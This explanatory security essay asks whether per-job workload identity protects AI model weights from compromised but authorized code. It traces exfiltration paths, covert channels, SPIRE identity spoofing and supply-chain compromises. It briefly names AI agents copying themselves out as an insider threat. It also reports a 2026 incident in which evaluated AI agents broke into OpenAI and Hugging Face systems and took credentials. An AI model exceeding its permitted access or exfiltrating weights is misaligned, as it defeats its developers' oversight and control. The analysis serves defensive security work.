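# Whether per-job workload identity protects model weights from authorized but compromised code

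## Workload identity, model weights and compromised code

Companies that train large AI models run them on clusters, groups of machines that share a queue of programs. A scheduler starts each queued program on one or more machines, and the running program is called a job. Training runs are jobs, and so are inference servers, which use a finished model to answer users' requests. Some jobs have to read the trained model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, but many don't. Workload identity is one way to tell these jobs apart. The cluster issues each running program a short-lived credential that proves to other systems which program it is, and the storage system releases the weights only to programs on its list. Per-job identity is the fine-grained form, which gives each job, or each kind of job, its own identity and permissions.

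A job that can read the weights can also copy them. If hostile code gets into that job, the credential stays valid, so the storage system has no basis to refuse the code's requests. The only remaining step is exfiltration, which means moving the weights out of the environment where they are supposed to stay.

### What the weights are and where copies sit

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why thieves would want an AI company's model weights more than its other secrets. The weights are the end product of the computing power, the training data and the algorithmic work. The report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 English words). In the podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and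 Harris, 2024), Nevo, whose team at RAND wrote the report, said that a thief with the weights can run the model independently. The developer's monitoring no longer applies, and the thief can fine-tune away any refusals the developer trained in.

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. Checkpoints are normally stored encrypted. When a job starts, it typically reads the checkpoint over the network into host memory (the machine's ordinary memory), decrypts it there, and passes it to the accelerators, the GPUs or similar chips that do the arithmetic. A large model does not fit on one accelerator, so each gets a slice of the weights. Copies therefore exist in storage, in host memory at least while the job loads, and in accelerator memory for as long as the job runs.

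Encryption in storage protects only the first of these. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the most heavily defended AI facilities, notes that data sits unencrypted in accelerator memory during computation. It calls for accelerators that decrypt the data themselves, so that the host never holds a readable copy, and finds that current commercial chips do not meet its requirements.

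Their draft also lists the kinds of work that need direct access to the weights: training, inference, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability, which is the study of a model's internal workings. RAND instead groups the work by setting, into training, research, internal deployment, deployment through a public interface, and deployment where another organization runs the model on its own premises. Under both classifications, several kinds of work have a legitimate need to read the weights, and they involve different software and different people.

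### How a job gets its identity

The Internet standards draft *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) defines a workload as software running for a specific purpose, possibly as several instances. Two schemes for giving workloads an identity come up often.

One belongs to Kubernetes, an open-source system that schedules programs on clusters. Its unit is the pod, one or more containers of software that run together on one machine, which Kubernetes calls a node. An operator creates a service account, a named identity for software as opposed to people, and writes that name into the pod's configuration. Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* describes what happens next:

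1. The pod starts on a node, and the kubelet, the Kubernetes agent on that node, requests a token from the cluster's control plane on the pod's behalf.
2. The control plane signs a token that contains the service account, the pod's name and unique ID, the node, the audience (the system that should accept the token) and an expiry time.
3. The kubelet places the token in a file inside the pod, where any container that mounts that file can read it. The token lasts an hour by default, and the kubelet replaces it before it runs out.
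4. The program presents the token to whatever system it wants to use, and that system checks the signature, audience and expiry.

To give each job its own identity, the operator has to create separate service accounts and write separate permissions for them. If a job's configuration names no service account, Kubernetes assigns the one called "default" in the job's namespace (a named subdivision of the cluster). An inference server and a usage dashboard in the same namespace can then share a service account, and a storage policy that checks only the account gives both the same access.

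The token is also a bearer credential, so anyone who holds it can use it until it expires. Deleting the pod invalidates the token early, but only for services that check with the cluster whether the pod still exists. A service that checks only the signature will keep accepting the token for the rest of its one-hour lifetime.

The other scheme is SPIFFE, an open standard for machine identity that works across clusters and clouds. Each workload gets a SPIFFE ID, which looks like a web address and consists of a trust domain (the organization or environment that issues the identity) followed by a path. The credential is a SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document (SVID), which contains a single SPIFFE ID and is valid if an authority within the trust domain has signed it. An SVID is either a signed token, much like the Kubernetes one, or an X.509 certificate, the format websites use to prove their identity.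 SPIFFE advises using certificates where possible, because an attacker who intercepts a token can replay it, while a certificate is used with a private key that the workload never sends.

Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, describes how SPIRE, a widely used implementation of the standard, decides which workload gets which SVID. An administrator first registers rules, for instance that any pod in a certain namespace with a certain service account may have a certain SPIFFE ID. A SPIRE agent runs on every node. When a program requests an identity, the agent identifies the process and its pod, then collects the pod's attributes, which are its namespace, service account, labels and container image. If those attributes include everything a rule requires, the agent returns the certificate and its key. A central SPIRE server signs the certificates, and SPIFFE's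 *SPIRE Concepts* explains that it uses one signing certificate for all the workloads in its trust domain. SPIRE calls the agent's check "workload attestation", although for a pod it is a software lookup and involves no signed evidence from hardware.

Both schemes depend on the node. In the Kubernetes design document *Bound Service Account Tokens*, the kubelet uses its own credentials to request tokens for the pods on its node. Unit 42 showed that an attacker with administrator rights on a SPIRE node can obtain the identities of the other workloads there, though it had not seen anyone do this outside the laboratory.

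The more important limit for weight theft, though, applies even when every node is sound. SPIRE and Kubernetes rely on attributes that describe how a program was launched, not what it does afterwards. Even requiring one exact container image doesn't help if the hostile code was already in the image when the company approved it.

### Authentication and authorization

Authentication establishes which program is making a request, and authorization determines what that program may read. One request usually triggers both, but different systems handle them. *Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone*, the SPIFFE standard's overview document, claims to address only authentication and traffic security. Permissions are set elsewhere, for example in a cloud provider's access rules. SPIFFE lists services from Amazon and Google that accept SVIDs, which is how a job's identity can carry permissions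 on a cloud storage bucket.

When an inference server requests a checkpoint, the storage system authenticates it by verifying the SVID's signature and expiry and reading the name. It then authorizes the request by checking whether that name may read that checkpoint and, if so, sends the data. A program with a forged credential fails authentication, but a log processor with a valid credential passes and is refused only because it isn't authorized to read the checkpoint.

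Neither check covers where the data goes next. The American standards institute NIST treats that as a separate control, called information flow enforcement. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce its definition, under which flow control regulates where information can travel, "in contrast to who is allowed to access the information". An operator can also use job identities in flow rules, for example to let a job open connections to one other job and nothing else. But issuing the identity doesn't create those rules. Somebody has to write them, and some other component has to enforce them.

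### How authorized code comes to be compromised

Authorized but compromised code is code that is permitted to read the weights and is acting for an attacker or outside its task. It has three origins:

- **A poisoned dependency.** An attacker plants hostile code in a library or tool that the job's own builders then install, much as some 18,000 organizations installed a tampered update from the software company SolarWinds.
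- **A flaw exploited while the job runs.** An attacker sends the job some input, such as a malformed request to an inference server, that makes it execute the attacker's instructions.
- **An insider or AI agent acting outside its task.** A person or an AI system with legitimate control over the job's code uses it to take the weights.

Machine-learning software is vulnerable to the first two. In the interview Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo said that the tools for training models and monitoring training runs have "enormous sprawling dependencies", and that the documentation for some of them warns against use in a secure environment. As for AI agents, Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned or compromised models that try to copy themselves out as a distinct insider threat. Their draft leaves defences specific to that threat for later versions.

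In all three cases the scheduler started the right program under the right account, and the credential is genuine. Short lifetimes and certificates with private keys were designed to stop a thief from using a stolen token on another machine, and they do make that harder. They do much less against code already inside the job, because the kubelet or the SPIRE agent keeps renewing the job's credential for as long as the job runs.

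### The security levels

How much this matters depends on the attacker. RAND's report introduced five security levels, each defined by the attacker that a system at that level should stop.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
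| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups; industrial spies; disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations they can mount more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the strongest states put first |

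RAND's standard is weaker for SL5 than for the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attacker, while at SL5 one need only be able to plausibly claim that the system would thwart most such operations. Thiergart and colleagues describe the SL5 attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. The scale is still in use, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for SL5 facilities.

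RAND explicitly excludes insiders from its SL2 threat model and first includes them at SL3. So a company could meet SL2 and still have no defense against an employee who edits a job that reads the weights. Poisoned dependencies and exploited flaws don't correspond to a single level, because attackers of very different skill use both.

### An example cluster

Some round numbers make the arguments easier to check. The following cluster is invented and describes no real company.

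| Feature | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Flagship model | 1 trillion parameters at 1 byte each, so 1 terabyte (TB) |
| Checkpoints in storage | 40, one of which is the finished flagship |
| Kinds of job | 200, of which 12 need the flagship |
| Normal output | 1 billion tokens a day at 4 bytes each, so 4 gigabytes (GB) a day |
| Output in the busy variant | 100 billion tokens a day, so 400 GB a day |

The 12 kinds of job that need the flagship include its inference server, its fine-tuning runs and the interpretability tools. The other 188 kinds do work such as cleaning data, processing logs, drawing dashboards and testing smaller models. The busy variant is there because the model's size relative to its ordinary traffic matters a good deal. The flagship is as large as 250 days of normal output, but only two and a half days of the busy variant's output.

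### Two views of what per-job identity achieves

If all 200 kinds of job share one identity that can read everything in storage, an attacker who compromises any of them, even the dashboard, can read all 40 checkpoints. If each kind instead has its own identity with only the permissions it needs, a compromised dashboard can read no weights, but 12 kinds of job can still read the flagship model's weights.

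One view is that per-job identity mainly reduces the blast radius, the set of assets exposed when one component is compromised. It does this for most compromises but not for the most important one, since an attacker inside one of the 12 can still read the flagship. On this view, identity is a useful routine practice, but other controls have to protect the weights.

The other view is that per-job identity also makes the attack meaningfully harder. Before, an attacker could pick the weakest of 200 targets. Now he has to get into one of 12, few enough for the company to watch and harden, or else break into something else first and work his way across, with more chances of being caught. Nevo's arithmetic about people suggests why having fewer readers might help. If 50 employees can read the weights and the company is 98 percent sure of each one, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the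 50th power, or about 36 percent (Nevo says 37).

How far that reasoning applies to jobs as well as people is debatable. The calculation treats each reader as an independent risk, but jobs often aren't independent. If all 12 load the same poisoned library, one attack compromises them all, so cutting the number of readers from 200 to 12 gains little against it. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed even about people. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access drops to the low tens, while others thought so deep a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

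The same attack can also cost some attackers much less than others. RAND warns against pricing an attack as if it had to be developed from nothing, because states keep and reuse stocks of tools and undisclosed software flaws, which makes each additional operation far less expensive. An obstacle that would lead a criminal group to choose an easier victim may be a modest extra expense for an intelligence agency.

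## Trace what a compromised job can do with a valid identity

The example cluster's flagship inference server is one of the 12 kinds of job that need the 1 TB checkpoint. Suppose the company has set up per-job identity well, so the server has its own service account and SPIFFE ID, and the only weights that identity may read are the flagship's. Suppose also that a Python library in the server's container image contains hostile code. The team that built the image installed the library in good faith, and the company tested and approved the image.

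### From the scheduler to the outside network

When an engineer submits the job, the Kubernetes control plane checks that they may create jobs in that namespace. A careful company also checks that the image carries its signature. The hostile code passes both checks because an authorized person submitted the job and the company signed the image with the compromised library already in it.

The SPIRE agent on the chosen node must have proved to the central SPIRE server that it runs on a legitimate machine. On Kubernetes, according to the engineering blog youngju.dev (2026), the server usually checks this by validating the agent's own service account token with the control plane. On the major commercial clouds, it can use the identity document the provider issues for each machine. The node in this example is sound, so the check succeeds, but it doesn't cover the programs that will run there.

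Once the inference server starts, it requests its identity from the agent through a local socket, a connection point that only programs on the same machine can reach. The server presents no password or key, and SPIFFE's specification for this interface forbids the agent to require one, because a program that has just started has no secret to authenticate with. The agent instead relies on its lookup of the calling process, which works well for telling the inference server from a log processor on the same node. But a library runs inside the process that loaded it, so the agent traces calls from the hostile library and from the server's own code to the same process and pod, and returns the same genuine SVID for both. Some systems also tie a credential to a hardware measurement of the code, but the measurement would match here because the company approved this exact image.

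The server then requests the flagship checkpoint, and the storage system sends it because the SVID is valid and its name is on the list. The hostile library doesn't have to make the request itself, because the server must load the weights to do its work and the library can wait until it does.

Once the weights are in the job's memory, nothing checks which code reads them. Operating systems keep processes out of one another's memory, but a library can normally read whatever the rest of its process can. Splitting the weights across several accelerators, often in several machines, doesn't help much, because every machine starts the job from the same image, so the hostile library is present on each machine that holds a slice.

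Thiergart and colleagues call for more secure accelerators that would also run only authorized, signed code. Such accelerators would make this step harder but would not prevent it. Thiergart and colleagues warn that current implementations have no mechanism to prevent composition attacks, in which an attacker combines operations that are each authorized. For example, copying a block of accelerator memory to the host and sending a block of host memory over the network can both be ordinary operations for an inference server.

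The last step is the outbound connection. Kubernetes lets a pod connect to any address unless an operator writes a network policy that restricts it. Such a policy, or a firewall, typically checks the destination address and port. The hostile code can send the data out if no rule exists or if it can use an allowed destination. An inference server always has some outbound path because it has to return answers to users.

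The flagship model's weights are 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits. Copying them takes 80 seconds at 100 Gbit/s and about 2.2 hours at 1 Gbit/s. If the company does not cap outgoing traffic, its staff have that long to notice the transfer and stop it.

An attacker who exploits a flaw in the running server has even less to do. The scheduler has already placed the job, the agent has issued the SVID and the weights are in memory, so he needs only an outbound connection to send the weights out.

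### Why shorter tokens and narrower permissions don't help here

Security guides often recommend both measures, with good reason. Google Cloud describes the current Kubernetes tokens as "much harder to steal and misuse" than the old permanent ones, but that helps only against an attacker who takes a token out of the job.

Shortening the token's lifetime would not stop hostile code from fetching its own copy of the weights from storage. The kubelet starts trying to replace a Kubernetes token once 80 percent of its lifetime has passed, which is after 48 minutes for the default token. The shortest lifetime an operator can request is 10 minutes. With that setting, a read at 100 Gbit/s finishes in 80 seconds, well within one token's life. At 1 Gbit/s the read takes 2.2 hours, during which the kubelet replaces the token about 16 times, and the hostile code can read each new token from the same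 file.

The company can't fix this by shortening the credential's lifetime further, because the real server has to read the same terabyte over the same network before it can answer anyone. A credential that lasts long enough for the real server to load the weights, with or without renewals, also gives compromised code enough time to read them.

Permissions have the same problem. The company has already cut this job's access from 40 checkpoints to one, and the thief wants that one. Making the access read-only doesn't prevent the theft, because copying a checkpoint requires only read access. Restricting the token's audience to the storage system doesn't prevent it either, because the checkpoint is stored there.

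A stricter company might let the server read the weights from storage once, at startup, and raise an alarm at any other read. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the American government's catalogue of security controls, includes measures of this type, such as setting conditions on when a system account may be used and monitoring for atypical use. They would help against hostile code that reads the weights from storage a second time. But code that copies the weights out of memory makes no request to storage, so the storage logs look normal.

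### Who may read, and where the data may go

All of these measures fall under access control, entry AC-3 in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. Entry AC-4, information flow enforcement, governs where the weights may go once access is granted. A company can implement it by blocking certain destinations, filtering messages by content, or using hardware that passes data in only one direction.

The catalogue also distinguishes discretionary from mandatory access control. Under discretionary access control, a program that has received information may pass it to any other program. Mandatory access control forbids the program to pass it to anyone unauthorized, and the system enforces that rule uniformly. A storage permission attached to a job's identity is discretionary, because the storage system's policy has no further effect on a copy of the checkpoint once it has been sent. For mandatory control, the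 company needs a component between the job and everything the job can send to. That component must act before the weights get out because, as NIST points out, a policy of either kind applies only within the system that enforces it.

Lampson described this gap in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He considered a customer who runs a program written by somebody else, which he called a service. The customer can restrict the service to the data it needs. But even if the customer prevents all unauthorized access, Lampson wrote, the service may still leak to its owner the data it was legitimately given. He called preventing this the confinement problem. He also noted that a leak generally leaves no sign, whereas a service that does its job badly produces wrong outputs that the customer can point to.

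The inference server closely fits his description. The AI company is the customer, the weights are the data it hands over, and the service is the server's software, including the hostile library. The attacker is in the position of the service's owner, waiting for the weights to arrive.

Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three categories, and each has a counterpart in the example cluster:

- **Storage channels.** The service writes the data somewhere that another program can read, such as a temporary file. The inference server could write pieces of the weights to a shared log directory.
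- **Legitimate channels.** The service hides the data in an output it is supposed to produce. Lampson's example was the bill for the service. For the inference server it would be the answers to users.
- **Covert channels.** The service signals through something nobody meant as communication, such as its effect on the system's load. The inference server could vary how long it takes to respond.

Noise doesn't close a covert channel. Lampson observed that a suitable encoding gets the information through however small the effect is, as long as it isn't zero, although the rate may be very low. The rate matters for a flagship model's terabyte of weights, because a channel that could leak a password in a minute might need centuries to leak them all.

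His simplest remedy was total isolation, under which the confined program calls no other program. He considered it impractical, and it would stop an inference server from answering anyone. His next rule was that if a confined program calls another program that isn't trusted, the second program must be confined too. Breaking this rule could expose the weights in the example cluster. Suppose the company blocks the inference server from the internet but lets it send logs to a log processor that can reach the internet. The log processor is one of the 188 kinds of job whose identities don't permit them to read the weights. If both jobs contain hostile code, the inference server can still send the weights to the log processor as log entries, and the log processor can send them out over the internet, without either job making a request that the storage system should have refused.

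Lampson proposed letting the customer determine everything the service puts into the remaining channels, with the operating system enforcing this. He acknowledged that enforcement might add a lot of overhead. If the customer could accept some leakage, limiting how much a covert channel could carry would add less. Thiergart and colleagues apply a similar idea to the whole network boundary. Their draft standard calls for a physical bandwidth limit around each weight enclave, the isolated part of the network that holds the weights, so that the weights can't get out even if other security measures fail.

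Something outside the job has to enforce the limit, whatever it is. If the inference server's own code counts the bytes it sends, a malicious library in the same process can disable or bypass the counter.

### Cases in machine-learning software

The cases below are evidence for the earlier part of the path to weight theft, in which hostile code gets into trusted software and starts to use what that software can reach. No published account of these cases describes the theft of a frontier model's weights. RAND wrote in 2024 that in at least one known case, and arguably two, a model among the most capable of its time had irreversibly leaked, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024, but that count covers leaks by any route.

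Attackers have put malicious code into trusted software before. In December 2022, a malicious package replaced a genuine dependency in the nightly test builds of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. In 2024, a developer discovered a backdoor that someone with maintainer rights had planted in xz, a compression tool included in many Linux systems.

The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026 resembles the hostile library in the example more closely. LiteLLM is a popular Python package for calling language models from different providers through a common interface. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had compromised five days earlier. They obtained a token for publishing LiteLLM through Trivy and used it on March 24 to upload two malicious versions to PyPI, the public index from which developers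 install Python packages.

The malicious LiteLLM versions were available for only 2 hours and 32 minutes, but users downloaded them more than 119,000 times, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). PyPI estimated that 40 to 50 percent of all LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version. A company that had locked its dependencies to checked versions would not have picked up the malware unless it updated them during that window.

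The malware in one version ran when a program used the affected part of LiteLLM. In the other it ran whenever Python started. Datadog Security Labs gives the sequence that followed:

1. It collected passwords, keys and other secrets from the machine.
2. It encrypted them.
3. It sent them to a web domain that included LiteLLM's name.
4. It installed a program to keep itself running.
5. It repeatedly contacted another server, and downloaded and ran whatever the attackers had placed there.
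6. If it found a usable Kubernetes service account token, it could create new pods with high privileges and spread through the cluster.

The secrets included the service account tokens. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, adds that the malware tried to retrieve secrets from Amazon's secret store and to get cloud access tokens from metadata servers, the local services that give cloud machines their credentials.

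Good workload identity would have reduced some of this harm. A stolen token would have expired within the hour, and if it lacked permission to create pods, the malware couldn't have used it to spread in the way Datadog describes. The fifth step matters for weights because it let the attackers run any program they liked from inside the infected job. In an inference server, that program could have copied the model regardless of the token's lifetime or permissions. The encryption in the second step is also a problem for flow control, because a filter can't recognize encrypted weights in outgoing messages. NIST's catalogue suggests decrypting such traffic or blocking it.

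LiteLLM often runs in front of a model rather than on the machines that hold it, so in the example cluster it might well belong to one of the 188 other kinds of job. PyTorch Lightning is closer to the weights because developers use it to write training code. On April 30, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* attributes this to a compromised publisher account and reports that the code gathered developers' credentials and published infected versions of packages. However, the maintainers' advisory, which appears in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), still described the cause as under investigation when they last updated it on May 12.

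A fine-tuning job that imports Lightning has the model in its own memory, so hostile code in the package could copy the weights. The maintainers told affected users to replace all exposed credentials, including those of service accounts, and to rebuild their systems from a clean state. Replacing stolen credentials is sensible because the old ones stop working, but a stolen checkpoint can't be revoked, so whoever has it can keep using it.

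Attackers can also get into a job without planting anything in its software. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Oligo Security had found a group of flaws in inference servers, which Oligo named ShadowMQ. The affected programs included Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and the open-source servers vLLM and SGLang. These servers received messages over unauthenticated network connections and used a tool called pickle to convert them into Python objects. Pickle can execute code contained in the data it converts, so anyone who could reach the connection could run their own code inside the inference server.

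The flaw had spread because developers copied code from one project to another. Oligo Security found that the vulnerable file in SGLang began with a note saying it was adapted from vLLM. Two inference servers from different projects can therefore contain the same mistake, so the 12 permitted kinds of job may present fewer than 12 independent obstacles. Meta, Nvidia and the vLLM and Modular projects fixed their versions, but Oligo described SGLang's fixes as incomplete.

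Oligo demonstrated the attack on TensorRT-LLM and Modular's server, and listed the theft of model data among the possible consequences. It also found thousands of exposed connections of the same general type on the public internet, some clearly belonging to production inference servers. It didn't report that anyone had used the flaws to steal a model.

Workload identity could have helped keep out attackers exploiting ShadowMQ. Oligo recommends authenticating these connections, for example with TLS, the protocol that secures websites, and SVIDs can serve as the certificates. A server that accepted messages only from named jobs would have rejected messages from any other sender before pickle processed them, so an attacker would have had to compromise one of those jobs first.

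## Measure what per-job identity takes away from an attacker

A company can roughly estimate the benefit of per-job identity by counting what each job can read before and after the change, and how many kinds of job would let an attacker take the flagship model's weights. It needs to correct both numbers for anything the jobs share, such as a library, a machine or the system that issues their identities. The corrected numbers describe the blast radius, but not whether the theft becomes more expensive, which depends on whether the attacker is a criminal, an insider or a state.

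### What each job can read

In the example cluster, one shared service account lets all 200 kinds of job read all 40 checkpoints, which makes 8,000 pairings of a kind of job with a checkpoint it can read. Per-job identity would reduce that to 200, even if every kind of job needed one checkpoint.

That figure overstates the protection for the flagship, because the number of job types that can read it falls from 200 to 12, a factor of about 17.

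Separation protects secrets scattered around a company better than it protects the finished flagship model, which is a single checkpoint that a thief can get with one permission. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that the techniques and know-how behind a model are in source code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and that a company generally can't isolate them as a single digital artifact. A thief who gets into one part of the company therefore learns only some of them.

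The count will be too low if the company includes only jobs that can read the finished flagship model. A checkpoint saved a day before training ended is probably almost as useful to a thief, so jobs that can read one count too. RAND (2024) lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways around a company's main defenses. In its recommendations for SL2, it describes keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems as critical. If five of the other 188 kinds of job can read a late training checkpoint, an attacker has 17 ways in rather than 12.

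It also goes wrong if one identity covers more jobs than its name suggests. Unit 42's example rule gives the same SPIFFE ID to any pod in a namespace called "default" that uses the default service account. The storage policy shows one identity, but anyone who can start such a pod can run a program that receives it. So for each identity on the flagship's access list, the company has to find every job that would match its rule.

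### How many ways in remain

Suppose attackers have an independent 1 percent chance each year of compromising each kind of job. Their chance of compromising at least one of *n* kinds in a year is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 86.6 percent for the 200 kinds that can read the flagship with a shared account, and 11.4 percent for the 12 that can read it with per-job identity. The average wait before attackers compromise a job that can read the flagship is therefore about 14 months with a shared account and nearly nine years with per-job identity.

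The 1 percent figure is invented, and no good data exist to replace it. RAND consulted 32 experts about the feasibility of 38 types of attack, and they agreed much more about the less capable attackers than about states. An estimate for an intelligence agency is therefore the least reliable. The table shows how much the yearly chance changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Shared account | Per-job identity |
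| --- | --- | --- |
| Every kind of job has a 1 percent risk | 86.6% | 11.4% |
| The 12 have a 5 percent risk and the other 188 have 1 percent | 91.8% | 46.0% |
| Each kind faces ten attacks a year, each with a 1 percent chance | Nearly 100% | 70.1% |
| One in five intruders in the other 188 works his way across to the flagship | 86.6% | 39.2% |
| The company cuts the risk of the 12 to 0.2 percent | 85.2% | 2.4% |

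The 12 are plausibly at higher risk because they include the inference server, which accepts public input, and all of them run machine-learning software with many dependencies. The dashboards and log processors may be less carefully written, but fewer strangers send them data.

Repeated attacks greatly reduce the benefit. RAND's feasibility scores are for a single operation, and RAND warns that the chance of at least one success is higher when many attempts are likely. An attacker who wants this particular model and can keep trying will eventually have a good chance of succeeding against 12 targets too.

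The last row is the table's best evidence that per-job identity does more than limit damage. Making the 12 kinds of job five times safer barely reduces the risk with a shared account, because the attacker can use one of the other 188. With per-job identity, the same work cuts the risk from 11.4 to 2.4 percent. Per-job identity therefore makes it worthwhile to spend money on hardening a few jobs, but it doesn't replace that hardening.

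### When the jobs share a library

These figures assume that jobs are compromised independently. A library that all 200 kinds of job load would break that assumption. If there is a 20 percent chance that someone poisons it during the year, and the other risks stay at 1 percent for each kind, the chance that hostile code gets into a job that can read the flagship is 89.3 percent with a shared account and 29.1 percent with per-job identity. If the chance of poisoning is 50 percent, the figures are 93.3 and 55.7 percent.

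Per-job identity reduces the original risk by 75.2 percentage points, but that reduction only matters in years when the library is clean. If the library has a chance *q* of being poisoned, the benefit is 75.2 × (1 − *q*) percentage points. If the library were the only risk, per-job identity would provide no benefit.

Which jobs load the library matters more than how many do. If only dashboards use a charting package, poisoning it gets the attacker nothing from the flagship once the dashboards have lost their access. If the fine-tuning jobs import the package, as they would with PyTorch Lightning, per-job identity doesn't remove any of the risk. A company can check this by listing the packages in the images of the 12 and marking those that several of them share.

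### Jobs that share a machine

Jobs can also share a node, and both SPIRE and Kubernetes trust the node. Unit 42 tested what happens to SPIRE when an attacker has root (full administrator rights) on one node.

The researchers registered an identity for a pod called workload-a and confirmed that the pod could fetch it. They then requested an identity from an ordinary process on the host, and the SPIRE agent refused. The agent identifies a process's pod by reading its control group, a label that Linux uses to keep a container's processes together. Root can change that label. When the researchers changed their process's label to match workload-a's, the agent issued it a valid token for workload-a. They also built a tool, Spooffe, that does this for every pod on the node.

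A more specific rule would not have stopped them. The agent uses the control group to identify the pod before looking up its attributes, so an attacker who fakes the control group acquires all of the victim's attributes at once, including the hash of its container image. Unit 42 recommends relying less on weak attributes, but it also recommends hardening nodes, restricting root access, and prohibiting containers with special privileges or access to the host.

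In the example cluster, this means a dashboard and the inference server are separate only if they never run on the same node, or if nobody who breaks into the dashboard can become root. Suppose the scheduler puts pods wherever there is room, and 30 of the other 188 kinds of job sometimes land beside one of the 12. If an intruder in one of those 30 can always get root, the attacker has 42 ways in and the yearly risk rises from 11.4 to 34.4 percent. If the intruder gets root one time in ten, the risk is 14.0 percent. If all 188 can land beside the 12 and root is always available, the risk returns to 86.6 percent, and separate identities give the flagship no protection.

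An attacker with root on the inference server's node can generally read the weights in that machine's memory without using the server's identity. Stealing the identity gives the attacker more of the weights when the company splits the model across machines. If four machines each hold a quarter of the weights, an attacker with root on one can read that quarter from memory, but can use the inference server's SVID to read the entire checkpoint from storage.

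The attacker may be able to obtain the inference server's identity even if the server runs on a node he doesn't control. Every SPIRE rule specifies a parent, which determines which agents may hand out the identity. The agents download their rules and obtain the matching SVIDs in advance. In Unit 42's example, the parent is the identity of the SPIRE agent's service account, which can cover the agents on every node in a cluster, so root on any of those nodes could expose the flagship's identities. Unit 42 advises assuming that root on a node gives access to every identity scoped to that node, so the scope set in the rules matters as much as where the jobs run.

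A company can fix both problems by reserving nodes for the 12 kinds of job and registering their identities only for the agents on those nodes. Some of the reserved machines will sometimes sit idle. Many companies already keep ordinary jobs off machines with accelerators because those machines are expensive. But operators still run some programs on every node, such as log collectors and monitoring agents, and these often have broad access to the host. If one of these programs can become root on a reserved node, it belongs in the count with the 12.

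### The system that issues the identities

The count should also include the SPIRE server. An attacker who controls it can add a rule that gives his own program the inference server's name, and the storage system would accept the resulting SVID.

For a company that previously used one shared account, per-job identity closes off 188 targets but adds a new one, the SPIRE server. If the server is as hard to compromise as an ordinary job, the yearly risk rises only from 11.4 to 12.2 percent. But the server can easily be less secure than an ordinary job. In Unit 42's test cluster, it ran as an ordinary pod. If such a pod shares a node with dashboards, an intruder who becomes root on that node can reach the server's memory and files, possibly including its signing key.

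A stolen signing key is worse than a stolen credential because an attacker can use it to sign new credentials on his own computer whenever he needs them, so short credential lifetimes don't limit him. RAND lists access to this kind of secret material as one way to undermine an access control system itself, as distinct from stealing someone's permission to use it.

### Secrets the agents reached in July 2026

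A recent incident shows how much access an attacker can gain from stored secrets. In July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of some of its models, AI agents running on those models broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that its services used. OpenAI's August technical report describes the credentials at both companies in much more detail.

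| Credential or secret | What the agents got with it | What a narrower version would have changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Service account token of a Hugging Face worker | A secret belonging to the company's Kubernetes access tool, and with it administrator-level read access to a cluster's inventory | An account with no permission to read that secret would have blocked this step |
| Three Kubernetes secrets at Hugging Face | Database credentials, messaging tokens, a code repository key, a cloud account key and dozens of outside API keys | Separate secrets for each service would have exposed fewer keys at a time |
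| Cloud credentials at OpenAI | 956 secrets from a central secrets service, including credentials for security monitoring | A credential limited to one service's own secrets would have exposed only those |
| Package server credential that many OpenAI research jobs shared | Administrator rights on the server, through a software flaw | Separate credentials would have shown which job was responsible, but the flaw might have worked with any of them |
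| Temporary credential of a Hugging Face node | Information about that node and its pod | It was already narrow, and the cluster refused wider requests |

Most of the right-hand column is conjecture. The agents were persistent and found several routes to similar credentials, so blocking one might only have delayed them. The exception is the node credential, because there the agent tried to go further. It asked for broader lists of the cluster's contents and for Kubernetes secrets, and the cluster denied both requests. That is good evidence that narrow permissions hold when tested, though it concerns one credential on one occasion.

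Some of the secrets were unnecessary. Delinea, which sells identity-security products, notes in *Every credential was a read* that the Hugging Face worker kept a fixed database password in its environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts. Anyone who can read such a variable has the password, which doesn't expire. If the database had accepted the worker's short-lived identity instead, the agents would have found no password to take. They could still have queried the database from inside the worker for as long as they controlled it.

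The same applies to weights. Suppose the company in the example moves to per-job identity but leaves an old storage key in its central secrets service, and the key can still read every checkpoint. Any job that can fetch the key can read the flagship, even if the new access list excludes that job. One forgotten key among 956 would be enough. The change is complete only when the company has found and revoked the old keys.

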